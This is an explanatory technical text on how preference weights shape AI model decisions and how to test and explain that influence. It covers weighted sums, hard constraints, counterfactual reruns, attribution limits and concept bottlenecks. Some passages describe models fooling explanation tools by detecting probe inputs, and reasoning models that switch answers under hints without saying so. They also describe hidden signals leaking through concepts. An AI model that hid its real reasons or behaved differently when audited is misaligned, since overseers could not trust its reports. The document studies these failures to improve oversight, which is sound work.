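In a weighted sum, a gain in any value can offset a loss in another. With weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness offsets a loss of up to 0.9 in harmlessness. A reply with scores (1, 0) would therefore beat A, by 0.90 to 0.83, even though it is as harmful as the scale allows. A user who chose those weights may have meant only that helpfulness is usually more important.

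Raising the weight on harmlessness means a larger gain on other values is needed to offset a loss of harmlessness, but it doesn't rule out the loss. At equal weights, a policy would still give up 0.3 in harmlessness for 0.31 in helpfulness. At a weight of zero, training gives the policy no incentive to avoid harm, even when avoiding it wouldn't reduce the other values. A positive weight can prevent a loss entirely only where the possible gains on other values are too small to outweigh it.

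A conditioned model is in effect a different policy for every vector, so a safety test at one setting covers only that setting. For example, a chatbot tested at equal weights writes B about the wasps' nest and passes, but a user who sets the helpfulness weight to 0.7 gets A. Testing 11 evenly spaced weights is better, but behaviour could still change between two of them.

A Lipschitz guarantee, which limits how much behaviour can change for a given change in the weight, would let a finite number of tests cover a whole range of weights. Suppose harmlessness could never change by more than twice the change in the weight. With tests at intervals of 0.1, every weight would be within 0.05 of a tested one, so harmlessness could be at most 0.1 lower than at the nearest tested weight. The result from Kubo and colleagues provides this kind of limit for ideal policies, but engineers would have to establish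 it separately for a trained network. A simpler precaution is to restrict the weights users can choose and test that range at close intervals, although this covers only the tested prompts.

### Choosing rewards that put one value first

A designer can choose rewards so that one value always comes first. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) call this ethical embedding in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. It starts from a ranking of values instead of weights. The best policy does as well as possible on the first value, and each later value only breaks ties left by those before it. The agent's own goal can appear in the ranking, but not at the top.

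In any finite environment, there are provably positive weights for which every policy that maximises the weighted reward also respects the ranking. In the original wasp example, suppose harmlessness comes first. Choosing A instead of B gains 0.4 in helpfulness and loses 0.6 in harmlessness, so the weight on harmlessness must be more than 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, times the weight on helpfulness. In general, the weight on the higher value, divided by the weight on the lower one, must exceed the largest ratio of gain to loss among all the policies that do worse on the higher value. With more than two values, the proof combines the lower ones into a single reward and repeats the argument.

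The environment has to be finite so that there is a largest ratio of helpfulness gained to harmlessness lost. If a reply lost only 0.001 in harmlessness for the same gain in helpfulness, the required ratio would be 400. If the losses could be arbitrarily small, no weight on harmlessness would be high enough.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also look for the smallest weights that work, assuming that rewards cost the designer something. In one example, the agent has four possible actions:

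| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Total with weights (3, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5 | 4 | −1 | 15 |
| a₂ | 1 | −2 | 8 | 33 |
| a₃ | 4 | 3 | 8 | 47 |
| a₄ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 26 |

Value 3 has the highest priority, followed by value 1 and then value 2. Actions a₂ and a₃ tie on value 3, and a₃ is better on value 1, so a₃ is the right choice. Weights of (10, 1, 100) also select a₃, but the smaller weights (3, 1, 4) are enough.

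The algorithm finds such weights by computing the policies that are best for some set of positive weights, picking the one that respects the ranking, and using linear programming to find weights for which that policy is best. In tests, this took less than five hours for environments with up to seven objectives and almost a million states. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of values, and a language model has far too many possible replies for this calculation.

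The guarantee applies only to policies that are optimal for the chosen weights, so an agent that hasn't finished learning may still break the ranking. The guarantee also leaves users little control. In the wasp example, every helpfulness weight below 0.6 puts harmlessness first, so a designer could safely let users choose any weight in that range, but the model would write B whichever of these weights they chose.

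### Removing options before weighing them

A hard constraint removes unacceptable options before the weights apply. *Bounded Morality* (2026) expresses this by giving an action its usual value if it satisfies the rules and a value of minus infinity if it doesn't. No gain elsewhere can offset minus infinity, so an action that breaks the rules ranks below every permitted action, whatever the weights are.

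Suppose a rule requires a harmlessness score of at least 0.4. This removes A and leaves B and E. E now wins when the helpfulness weight is above about 0.66, and B wins below that. E could not win under any weights while A was available, so the rule both excludes the harmful reply and makes a useful compromise reachable. Users can still express a preference between helpfulness and harmlessness, but A cannot be selected under any value vector.

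To guarantee behaviour, a rule has to operate separately from the part of the model that the value vector influences. An instruction in the prompt never to write harmful replies is an input that the model may ignore, and a large penalty during training discourages such replies without ruling them out. A program that checks every finished reply and blocks those that fail does give a guarantee, provided that it doesn't take the value vector as input. However, the guarantee covers only what the program checks. If it blocks replies that a reward model scores below 0.4, a harmful reply that scores 0.6 will still reach the user.

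Rules can also conflict. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) notes that rules often have exceptions and that safety constraints can be impossible to satisfy together. In the door example, one rule might be never to unlock the door while a stranger is trying the handle, and another never to lock it during a fire. If a stranger tries the handle during a fire, both options have a value of minus infinity, so the formula ranks neither above the other. A chatbot can usually refuse to answer, but the door has to be either locked or unlocked. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which rule gives way, or what the system does when every option breaks a rule.

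## Does changing the vector show why a decision was made?

Suppose a chatbot with a helpfulness weight of 0.8 writes reply A about the wasps' nest, including the method that could set fire to the roof. Someone who asks why might want to know what priorities the user set, whether those priorities affected this reply, or how the model produced the reply from the question and the priorities. A log of the vector shows the priorities, and running the model again with a different vector shows whether they affected the reply, but neither shows how the model produced it.

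The log can still settle some disputes, such as whether the user chose a risky setting. But it can't show whether the vector affected the model's decision, because the log would be the same either way.

### Rerunning the case with a different vector

A counterfactual test runs the model again on the same input with only the value vector changed. Researchers ask similar questions about reinforcement learning agents, such as whether an agent would have chosen a different action if it had preferred a different objective (*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

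In the wasp example, the chatbot writes A at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and B at 0.2, so the weight affects the reply. To find where the choice switches, a tester can repeatedly try the midpoint of the remaining range:

| Run | Helpfulness weight | Reply | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | B | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.65 | A | 0.5 to 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.575 | B | 0.575 to 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.6125 | A | 0.575 to 0.6125 |

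Two more runs narrow the range to less than 0.01. The tester can then say that the chatbot wrote A because the helpfulness weight was above about 0.6, which is more informative than saying that the weight was 0.8.

This search assumes that the reply switches only once between 0.2 and 0.8. A trained network might switch to B, back to A and then to B again, so it is safer to test evenly spaced weights as well. With three or more values there is no single switching point, because the effect of lowering the helpfulness weight can depend on whether the user raises the weight for harmlessness or brevity to compensate.

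Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which makes a single rerun unreliable. Suppose the model writes A 70% of the time at a weight of 0.8 and 20% of the time at 0.2. The weight clearly matters, but a single rerun at 0.2 could still produce A. The tester can generate many replies at each weight, or keep one reply fixed and compare its probability under the two vectors. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They hold a response fixed and measure how changing the prompt alters the model's next-token probabilities, which also shows where in the response the change has an effect.

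If changing the vector changes the reply and chance can't explain the difference, the vector affects the model's output for this input, but it may not for other inputs. If the reply stays the same, the model may not be using the vector, or the same reply may be best at both settings.

The test also can't show how the model uses the weight. One model might estimate how helpful and harmless each reply is and compare the weighted totals. Another might follow a crude rule, such as writing a long reply whenever the helpfulness weight is above 0.6. Both switch to the long reply at 0.6 on the wasp question, but they differ on a question about baking bread, where a long reply is just as harmless as a short one. The first model writes the long reply about bread at any positive helpfulness weight, while the second still switches at 0.6. Testing more questions rules out some accounts of how the model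 works, but several may still fit all the results.

Some explanations also include what the alternative would have gained and lost. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey by Gajcin and Dusparic, describes methods for producing them for agents with several objectives. For the wasps, such an explanation might be that B would have been 0.6 more harmless but 0.4 less helpful. This is true of the replies, but it is the model's reason only if the model made that comparison, and a conditioned policy can choose a reply without making it.

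### Models that agree on all their training data

Recall the company whose logs always have a harmlessness weight of 0.9 for children's accounts and 0.3 for adults'. Let c be 1 if a message looks like a child's and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that c is always right in the logs. Three models each compute a caution score, and each writes B about the wasps if the score is above 0.4:

- The vector model uses the harmlessness weight v as its score.
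- The proxy model ignores v and uses 0.3 + 0.6c.
- The mixed model averages these two scores.

| Message | Harmlessness weight | Vector model | Proxy model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult's, as in the logs | 0.3 | 0.3, writes A | 0.3, writes A | 0.3, writes A |
| Child's, as in the logs | 0.9 | 0.9, writes B | 0.9, writes B | 0.9, writes B |
| Adult's, weight changed | 0.9 | 0.9, writes B | 0.3, writes A | 0.6, writes B |
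| Child's, weight changed | 0.3 | 0.3, writes A | 0.9, writes B | 0.6, writes B |

The models have the same scores throughout the logs, but the correct explanations of their decisions differ. When a child asks about wasps, both models leave out the dangerous method, the vector model because the account has a high harmlessness weight and the proxy model because of the child's spelling.

The counterfactual test distinguishes the vector model from the proxy model, but it can mislead a tester about the mixed model. Lowering the weight on the child's account doesn't change the mixed model's reply, because the message's style is enough to keep the score above 0.4. A tester who looked only at this reply would conclude that the model doesn't use its vector. But the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so it is better to measure scores or probabilities where possible, and to test adults' messages too.

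The changed rows are also combinations that never occurred in training. A real network's behaviour on such inputs may partly be an accident of training, so it is weak evidence about how the network handles familiar ones.

### Dividing the credit between inputs

Feature attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for one output. Many use Shapley values, an idea from game theory. An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the inputs are switched one at a time from a baseline to their actual values, taken over all possible orders.

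Reply A's helpfulness adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to its weighted total. With a baseline weight of 0.5 and a baseline score of 0.5, it would add 0.25. The difference of 0.47 has to be divided between the weight and the score.

| Order | Steps | Credit to weight | Credit to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight first | 0.25 → 0.40 → 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Score first | 0.25 → 0.45 → 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.21 | 0.26 |

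The credits add up to the whole difference, a property called completeness. They also depend on the baseline. If the baseline weight were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the weight's credit would be −0.07, even though raising the weight would still raise the total.

This method works well in the proxy example. With an adult's account as the baseline, the difference in caution for a child's account is 0.6. The method attributes all of this difference to the weight in the vector model, all of it to c in the proxy model, and 0.3 to each in the mixed model. It therefore detects the mixed model's use of the vector, which a test of the reply alone could miss.

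A different version fills in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. In the logs, a child's message always comes with a weight of 0.9, so knowing either input is as good as knowing both. This version divides the credit equally in all three models, even when a model never reads one of the inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that this version can give a lot of credit to irrelevant features.

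### Why attributions can be as uninformative as guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that positive credit does not, in general, mean that raising an input would raise the output, and that zero credit does not, in general, mean that the input doesn't matter. People often make both inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

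Even in a model with one input, the credit given to a weight doesn't show how raising that weight further would change the output. Suppose caution rises from 0 at a harmlessness weight of 0 to 0.9 at a weight of 0.5, then falls linearly to 0.5 at a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.8, caution is 0.66. With a baseline of 0, the weight gets credit of +0.66, but raising it further would lower caution. In a second model, caution rises steadily and reaches 0.66 at the same weight. The weight gets the same credit, but raising it further would increase caution.

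The theorem generalises this to every method that is complete and "linear". A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. Two widely used methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values), have both properties. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when an input changes slightly. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, any local behaviour can occur with any amount of credit. No rule based on the credit can then guarantee a hit rate higher than its false-alarm rate, so the user can't be sure of doing better than random guessing.

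The theorem doesn't cover linear models, where most attribution methods give the right answer. It is also a worst-case result, so the methods might work better on models trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on small changes around the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

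They recommend running the model many times with different inputs, as a counterfactual test does, but the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. In one of their examples, where the output can't change faster than the inputs do, it takes about 20,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting whether small changes to ten inputs matter. By the same formula, a single input takes only five. Value vectors are usually short, so testing them this way is practical even when testing every word of a prompt isn't.

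A model can also be designed to produce misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that used only race or gender to make decisions for real inputs. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered inputs, which often look different from real ones. The classifiers detected these inputs and used harmless features for them, so in most cases the explanations no longer ranked race or gender first. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt at a defence.

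A dishonest company could use a similar trick to make its value vector look important. Counterfactual tests can be fooled this way too, because they also query the model with changed inputs. But if testers use ordinary questions and vectors that users might really choose, the test inputs will contain little that the model could use to distinguish them from normal use.

### Estimating weights from many choices

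A single decision gives little evidence of a model's priorities, but a large number of decisions can reveal the weights that best describe those priorities. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses terms from economics to distinguish a language model's stated preferences, which are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, from its revealed preferences, which are the patterns in its concrete decisions.

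The usual method fits a formula to choices between pairs of options:

P(choose option 1) = σ(b + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …)

Here σ is the logistic function, each d is option 1's lead over option 2 on one value, each β is the fitted weight of that value, and b allows for a bias such as favouring whichever option comes first. For A against B in the wasp example, the leads are 0.4 and −0.6. Fitted weights of 6 and 4 would make the choice a tie, as preference weights of (0.6, 0.4) do. Only the proportions can be compared with the user's vector, because the overall size of the fitted weights reflects how consistent the choices are. If the user had set (0.8, 0.2), these fitted weights would mean that the model acted as if harmlessness had twice the weight requested.

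Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a more elaborate formula that psychologists developed to explain polite speech. In their stories, someone has baked a cake or written a poem and asks what the speaker thinks of it. The language model sees the speaker's true opinion, from 1 to 5 stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The formula gives each reply a total

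U = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression

and makes replies with higher totals more likely. Information is how well a listener could work out the true opinion, and kindness is how good the listener would feel about the opinion they inferred. Impression is how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. A program then finds the weights, and the projected balance, that best explain the choices.

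Murthy and colleagues fitted this formula to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI under different instructions. Telling a model to be informative raised the weight on information, as expected. Telling it to make the listener feel good mainly raised the weight on impression and lowered the weight on information. The projected balance also moved sharply towards kindness. The models' answers therefore seem to have been influenced more by appearing kind than by kindness as the formula defines it, which the instruction alone would not reveal. The instructions also shifted the models' weights more than people's.

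These weights depend on the formula. If something other than its three terms influences the language models' choices, the program has to attribute that influence to one of the three. The fitted values predicted unseen choices with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen values. The formula therefore captures part of the behaviour, but a different one might fit just as well.

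In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted weights to the choices of 21 language models acting as judges. Each judge chose the better of two replies and separately compared them on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. Weights fitted to different halves of a judge's choices were nearly the same, with a reliability of at least 0.91. The correlation between different judges' weights averaged only 0.61. Among the 19 judges without a severe bias towards one position, pairs that chose different winners agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to come from weighting the attributes differently, though they agreed less often on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy.

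Cao and colleagues then named six criteria in the judges' prompts. For one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this brought the choices closer to the reference answers but moved the fitted weights further from the target weights. The prompts didn't include numerical weights, so this didn't directly test a value vector, but it shows that better choices don't prove that a judge has adopted the intended priorities. Cao and colleagues add that fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation.

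### Asking the model for its weights

A simpler approach is to ask the model what mattered most. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four models, each with and without reasoning, choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. Attribute weights fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices. But the attribute the models named as most important had the largest fitted effect only 61% of the time.

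When Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in less than 1% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random. Some of the mismatches may also come from errors in the fitted weights, which mispredicted a fifth of the choices.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) reduced this uncertainty by setting the weights in advance. They invented 100 shoppers, each with five random weights for a product such as a flat or a refrigerator, and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on examples of the shoppers' choices. The weights never appeared in the training data. The weights fitted to the models' later choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the true ones. The models' reports of their weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the fitted ones. Before training, these correlations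 were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Training the models to report the weights of half the shoppers raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75.

Even an accurate report may not come from the model observing its decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training might also have stored a fact such as "this shopper cares about ceilings", which the model later looks up. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

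Good choices also don't guarantee good reports. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B and compared two stages of training. At the earlier stage, the weights fitted to the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but the model's reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the fitted weights. At the later stage, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Testing only the choices would have shown a modest improvement and missed the large change in how reliable the reports were. In these studies the weights came from training, not from an input. A model with a value vector in its prompt could simply repeat the numbers, so its report would be even weaker evidence of how it used them.

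People's accounts of their priorities are also imperfect. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the correlation between answers to a values questionnaire and decisions in realistic dilemmas averaged 0.32 for ten language models and 0.41 for people.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader might expect that reasoning to mention any input that changes the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The models answered each question first without a hint, then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

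In 10,276 cases, models switched to an answer suggested by a hint in the text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates. It was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% when it referred to an earlier conversation.

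Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in two other ways. Phrase matching alone gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. Using three other language models to classify the remaining cases raised it to 82.6%. This combined method differed most from Claude's classification on the professor's opinion, at 97.3% against 53.9%. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude often classified the answer as not depending on that opinion. The models' ranking also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the combined method and seventh by Claude's classification.

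A model can also make the opposite error and cite an input that has little effect. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system, for example in healthcare or fraud detection. Tafveez then changed one detail in cases where a model had skipped the inspection, and asked again. The ranges in the table cover the four models, except in the last row.

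| Change | Switched to inspecting | Explanation mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection became free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Possible problem became more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A named report replaced scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| Probability of a problem rose to 70% (Sonnet 4.6 only) | 30% | 92–97% |

Raising the probability of a problem changed fewer decisions than it should have if the models were calculating expected points, as most of the explanations suggested. A failed launch lost 150 points, and an inspection lost at most 60. If every undiscovered problem made the launch fail, inspecting would lose fewer points on average whenever the probability was above 40%. Raising it to 70% switched only 9% of o3's decisions and 19% of GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.8 was the exception, with 66% of its decisions switched.

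Tafveez selected cases in which each change could plausibly matter, so these percentages don't show how often such changes matter in general. Replacing scattered records with a named report also changed some other wording. But the results show that whether an explanation mentions an input is not reliable evidence of whether that input affected the decision.

Like the probability in this test, preference weights in a prompt are explicit numbers that are easy to mention. If a chatbot says it included the risky method because the user wanted 80% helpfulness, it might still have given the same reply at 20%. Rerunning the prompt at 20% would show whether it does.

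When a model's reasoning leaves out an influential input, rerunning the model with that input changed can reveal its influence, but not the steps between the input and the decision. Im and colleagues studied how a suggestion shaped the reasoning of two small models when that reasoning never mentioned it. Comparing next-token probabilities with and without the suggestion helped them form hypotheses about the model's computation, which they could then test by changing its internal activations.

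## Which designs keep the part played by values readable?

Rerunning a model with a value changed can show that the value affected a decision, but the steps in between stay hidden inside the network. Some designs make the last step simple enough for a person to check, either by adding up scores for named values or by letting the decision depend only on a few named concepts. How much a person can then read depends on how the model computes those scores or concepts, and on whether information can bypass them.

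### Weighted sums of named scores

Linear scalarisation makes each value's contribution easy to read. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, reply A about the wasps' nest beats reply B by 0.20. Helpfulness contributes 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to that lead, and harmlessness contributes 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.12. The program compares two actual replies by adding these contributions, so dividing the credit doesn't require a baseline, as it would with feature attribution.

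*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward model of this kind, called ArmoRM. A linear layer on top of an 8-billion-parameter language model gives each reply 19 scores, for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A smaller network, called a gate, computes the weights from the prompt, so users don't set them. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Safety can therefore get a large weight when a prompt is likely to draw dangerous replies and a small one when the prompt is a maths problem.

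Because the gate depends only on the prompt, two replies to the same prompt get the same weights, and the difference between their overall scores is exactly the sum of the contributions from the individual scores. If one reply scored higher mostly because of its length, an engineer could see that and correct it.

Most of the scores turned out to be strongly correlated with length, so Wang and colleagues adjusted them:

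adjusted scoreᵢ = scoreᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity score

Each λᵢ sets how much of the verbosity score is subtracted from another score, and is chosen so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This makes the gate's weights harder to interpret. Suppose the gate gives 0.6 to helpfulness, 0.4 to correctness and almost nothing to verbosity, and the two λs are 0.5 and 0.25. The total then includes −(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = −0.4 times the verbosity score, a penalty that someone looking only at the gate's weights would miss.

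The readable last step didn't reduce accuracy. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two replies, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from. It gained most on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat (76.8 against 65.1), and lost a little on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4). ArmoRM also had additional training data, so the named scores may not explain the gain.

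The scores remain opaque. A person can see that reply A got 0.9 for helpfulness but not what in the reply earned it, and the name doesn't guarantee that the score measures helpfulness. The gate is opaque too, since it has three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) can examine the direction in the model's activations that raises each of the 19 scores, but it doesn't include the gate in a single reward direction, because that direction changes with the prompt. Replacing the gate with weights from the user would make the weighting readable, but the weights would no longer adapt to the question.

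### Splitting up an agent's expected rewards

An agent's choices have consequences over many later steps, so its scores have to be predictions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the expected return of action a in state s into one part for each type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

The agent takes the action with the highest total, and the differences between the parts show why it preferred one action to another.

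When there are many types of reward, a "minimal sufficient explanation" picks out the most important differences in reward between two actions. Suppose a spacecraft fires its main engine instead of doing nothing, and the differences are +6 for speed, +3 for distance to the landing pad, +1 for avoiding a crash, −5 for fuel, −2 for tilt and −0.5 for contact with the ground. The disadvantages add up to 7.5, and the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is speed and distance, with a total of 9. To show why speed alone wasn't enough, the explanation also includes the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs speed's 6, which is fuel and tilt, with a total of 7. It leaves out crash avoidance and ground contact.

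Agents in the simulator Lunar Lander landed safely, but this kind of explanation showed that their choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as rewards for slowing down and approaching the pad. Even close to the ground, the crash penalty hardly affected their choices. Watching the landings would not have revealed this reliance on shaping rewards.

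But the parts have to be trained correctly. An earlier method, HRA, trains each part as if all later actions will serve that type of reward alone. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood just below a treasure that would end the game. One part predicted that the agent could still collect some gold elsewhere if it didn't take the treasure yet, and another predicted that it would get the treasure anyway. The agent added these predictions together and walked into a wall until the episode ended. The parts correctly show why it chose the wall, but their predictions of what would happen were wrong.

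Juozapaitis and colleagues instead train every part on the action with the highest total. They prove that this gives the correct parts in environments small enough for the agent to store a value for every state and action. A neural version learned the best route in the grid world and landed safely in Lunar Lander, so splitting the rewards didn't prevent good performance.

### Do users notice the effect of their weights?

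In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let people weight values directly. GPT-4o scored posts from each participant's Twitter/X feed on 19 Schwartz values, from 0 to 6, and participants used sliders to set each value's weight between −1 and 1. Each score is multiplied by its weight, and the posts with the highest totals go to the top. With weights of 0.5 for caring, −0.25 for achievement and 0 for the other values, a post that scores 6 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

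GPT-4o's scores differed from the consensus of human raters by 0.95 points on average, slightly less than an individual rater's did (1.07). But a post can score 0 either because it has nothing to do with a value or because it opposes it. A user who is tired of attacks on tradition can therefore use the tradition slider to promote posts in favour of it, but not to rank the attacks below unrelated posts.

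In the first experiment, 141 people saw their usual feed beside one ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 89.7% for caring but 47.1% for avoiding upsetting others.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider correctly identified the resulting feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. If people either recognise a feed or guess, the second group recognised it in only about 23% of trials. This drop comes from an exploratory analysis, and there was no clear further decline as people changed more sliders.

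Anyone with the scores and weights can calculate exactly why a post ranks where it does, but users who see only the feed often can't recognise their own priorities in it. Showing each value's contribution beside the post might help, although the experiments didn't test this. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that a weighted sum can't express conditions, such as wanting posts about caring and security only when the subject is politics.

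### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models of the form f(g(x)), in which g predicts named concepts from the input and f makes the decision from those concepts alone. In the wasp example, g would score each reply for helpfulness and harmlessness, and f would use those scores to choose between the replies without access to their text.

People can also correct the concepts. If a model mistakes a smudge on a knee x-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can change that concept and see how the predicted severity of arthritis changes. In simulations, such corrections made the predictions substantially more accurate.

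Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. Independent training trains f on the true concepts. Sequential training trains g first, then trains f on g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to predict both the concepts and the final answer. The x-ray task had ten concepts, and the other task was to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

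| Training | X-ray error (in grades) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the x-rays. On the birds, it added 6.5 percentage points of error with independent training but only 2.4 with joint training. Some of the joint model's advantage may come from information unrelated to the concepts.

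### How information leaks through a concept

Suppose a chatbot company counts a reply as harmless if its harmlessness score is above 0.5. The model gives harmless replies a score of 0.9 if they mention a sponsor's product and 0.8 if they don't. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so a test of concept accuracy finds no errors. If the last step recommends only replies with scores above 0.85, it recommends the ones that mention the sponsor's product, and the stated reason is that those replies are harmless.

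Concepts can leak extra information without anyone intending it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and should have been useless. The model was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The network's confidence that a digit is a 4 depends on how closely it resembles one, and this resemblance contains information about which digit it is. They had trained the concept part first, without reference to odd and even numbers, so training on the odd-even task didn't cause the leakage.

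Joint training adds such an incentive. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) repeated the x-ray task with only one concept at a time. Models given the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to predict the concept, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. A single number labelled as one symptom therefore contained most of what the model could learn from the whole x-ray. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as models given the true value.

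Some natural repairs don't work. Mahinpei and colleagues tried giving the model an extra unlabelled number to hold whatever the concepts left out. In a test with three independent concepts and labels for only two, the extra number didn't reliably capture the third, and the scores for the two labelled concepts still carried information about it. Making the concept scores uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other.

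*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a "hard" bottleneck, which rounds each concept to yes or no before the last step. In the sponsor example, 0.9 and 0.8 both become "yes" and the hidden signal disappears. Rounding is less effective when there are many concepts, because a long list of yes-or-no answers can still contain a lot of information. Combining rounding with independent training is safer, since the last step then learns only from true concepts and can't learn a code hidden in the predicted ones.

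### Measuring leakage

Researchers have proposed several tests for leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. For the odd and even digits, that is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. The paper's method reduces leakage by restricting which concepts can influence which outputs.

A surplus of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because a model may leak and still predict the concepts badly. With all ten true concepts, the x-ray error falls to 0.16, below the joint model's 0.42. The joint model therefore has no surplus, although the tests with single concepts show that joint training puts other information into the scores.

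In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues measure information instead of accuracy. Their main score is how much more a predicted concept reduces uncertainty about the final answer than the true concept does. A second score applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. Across eight datasets, the main score had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with how badly models responded when the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones. Two models had the same near-perfect accuracy on the concepts and the task, but one responded much worse to these replacements. Replacing a predicted value of 0.9 with the true value of 1 barely corrects the concept, but it removes any information the model had stored in the difference.

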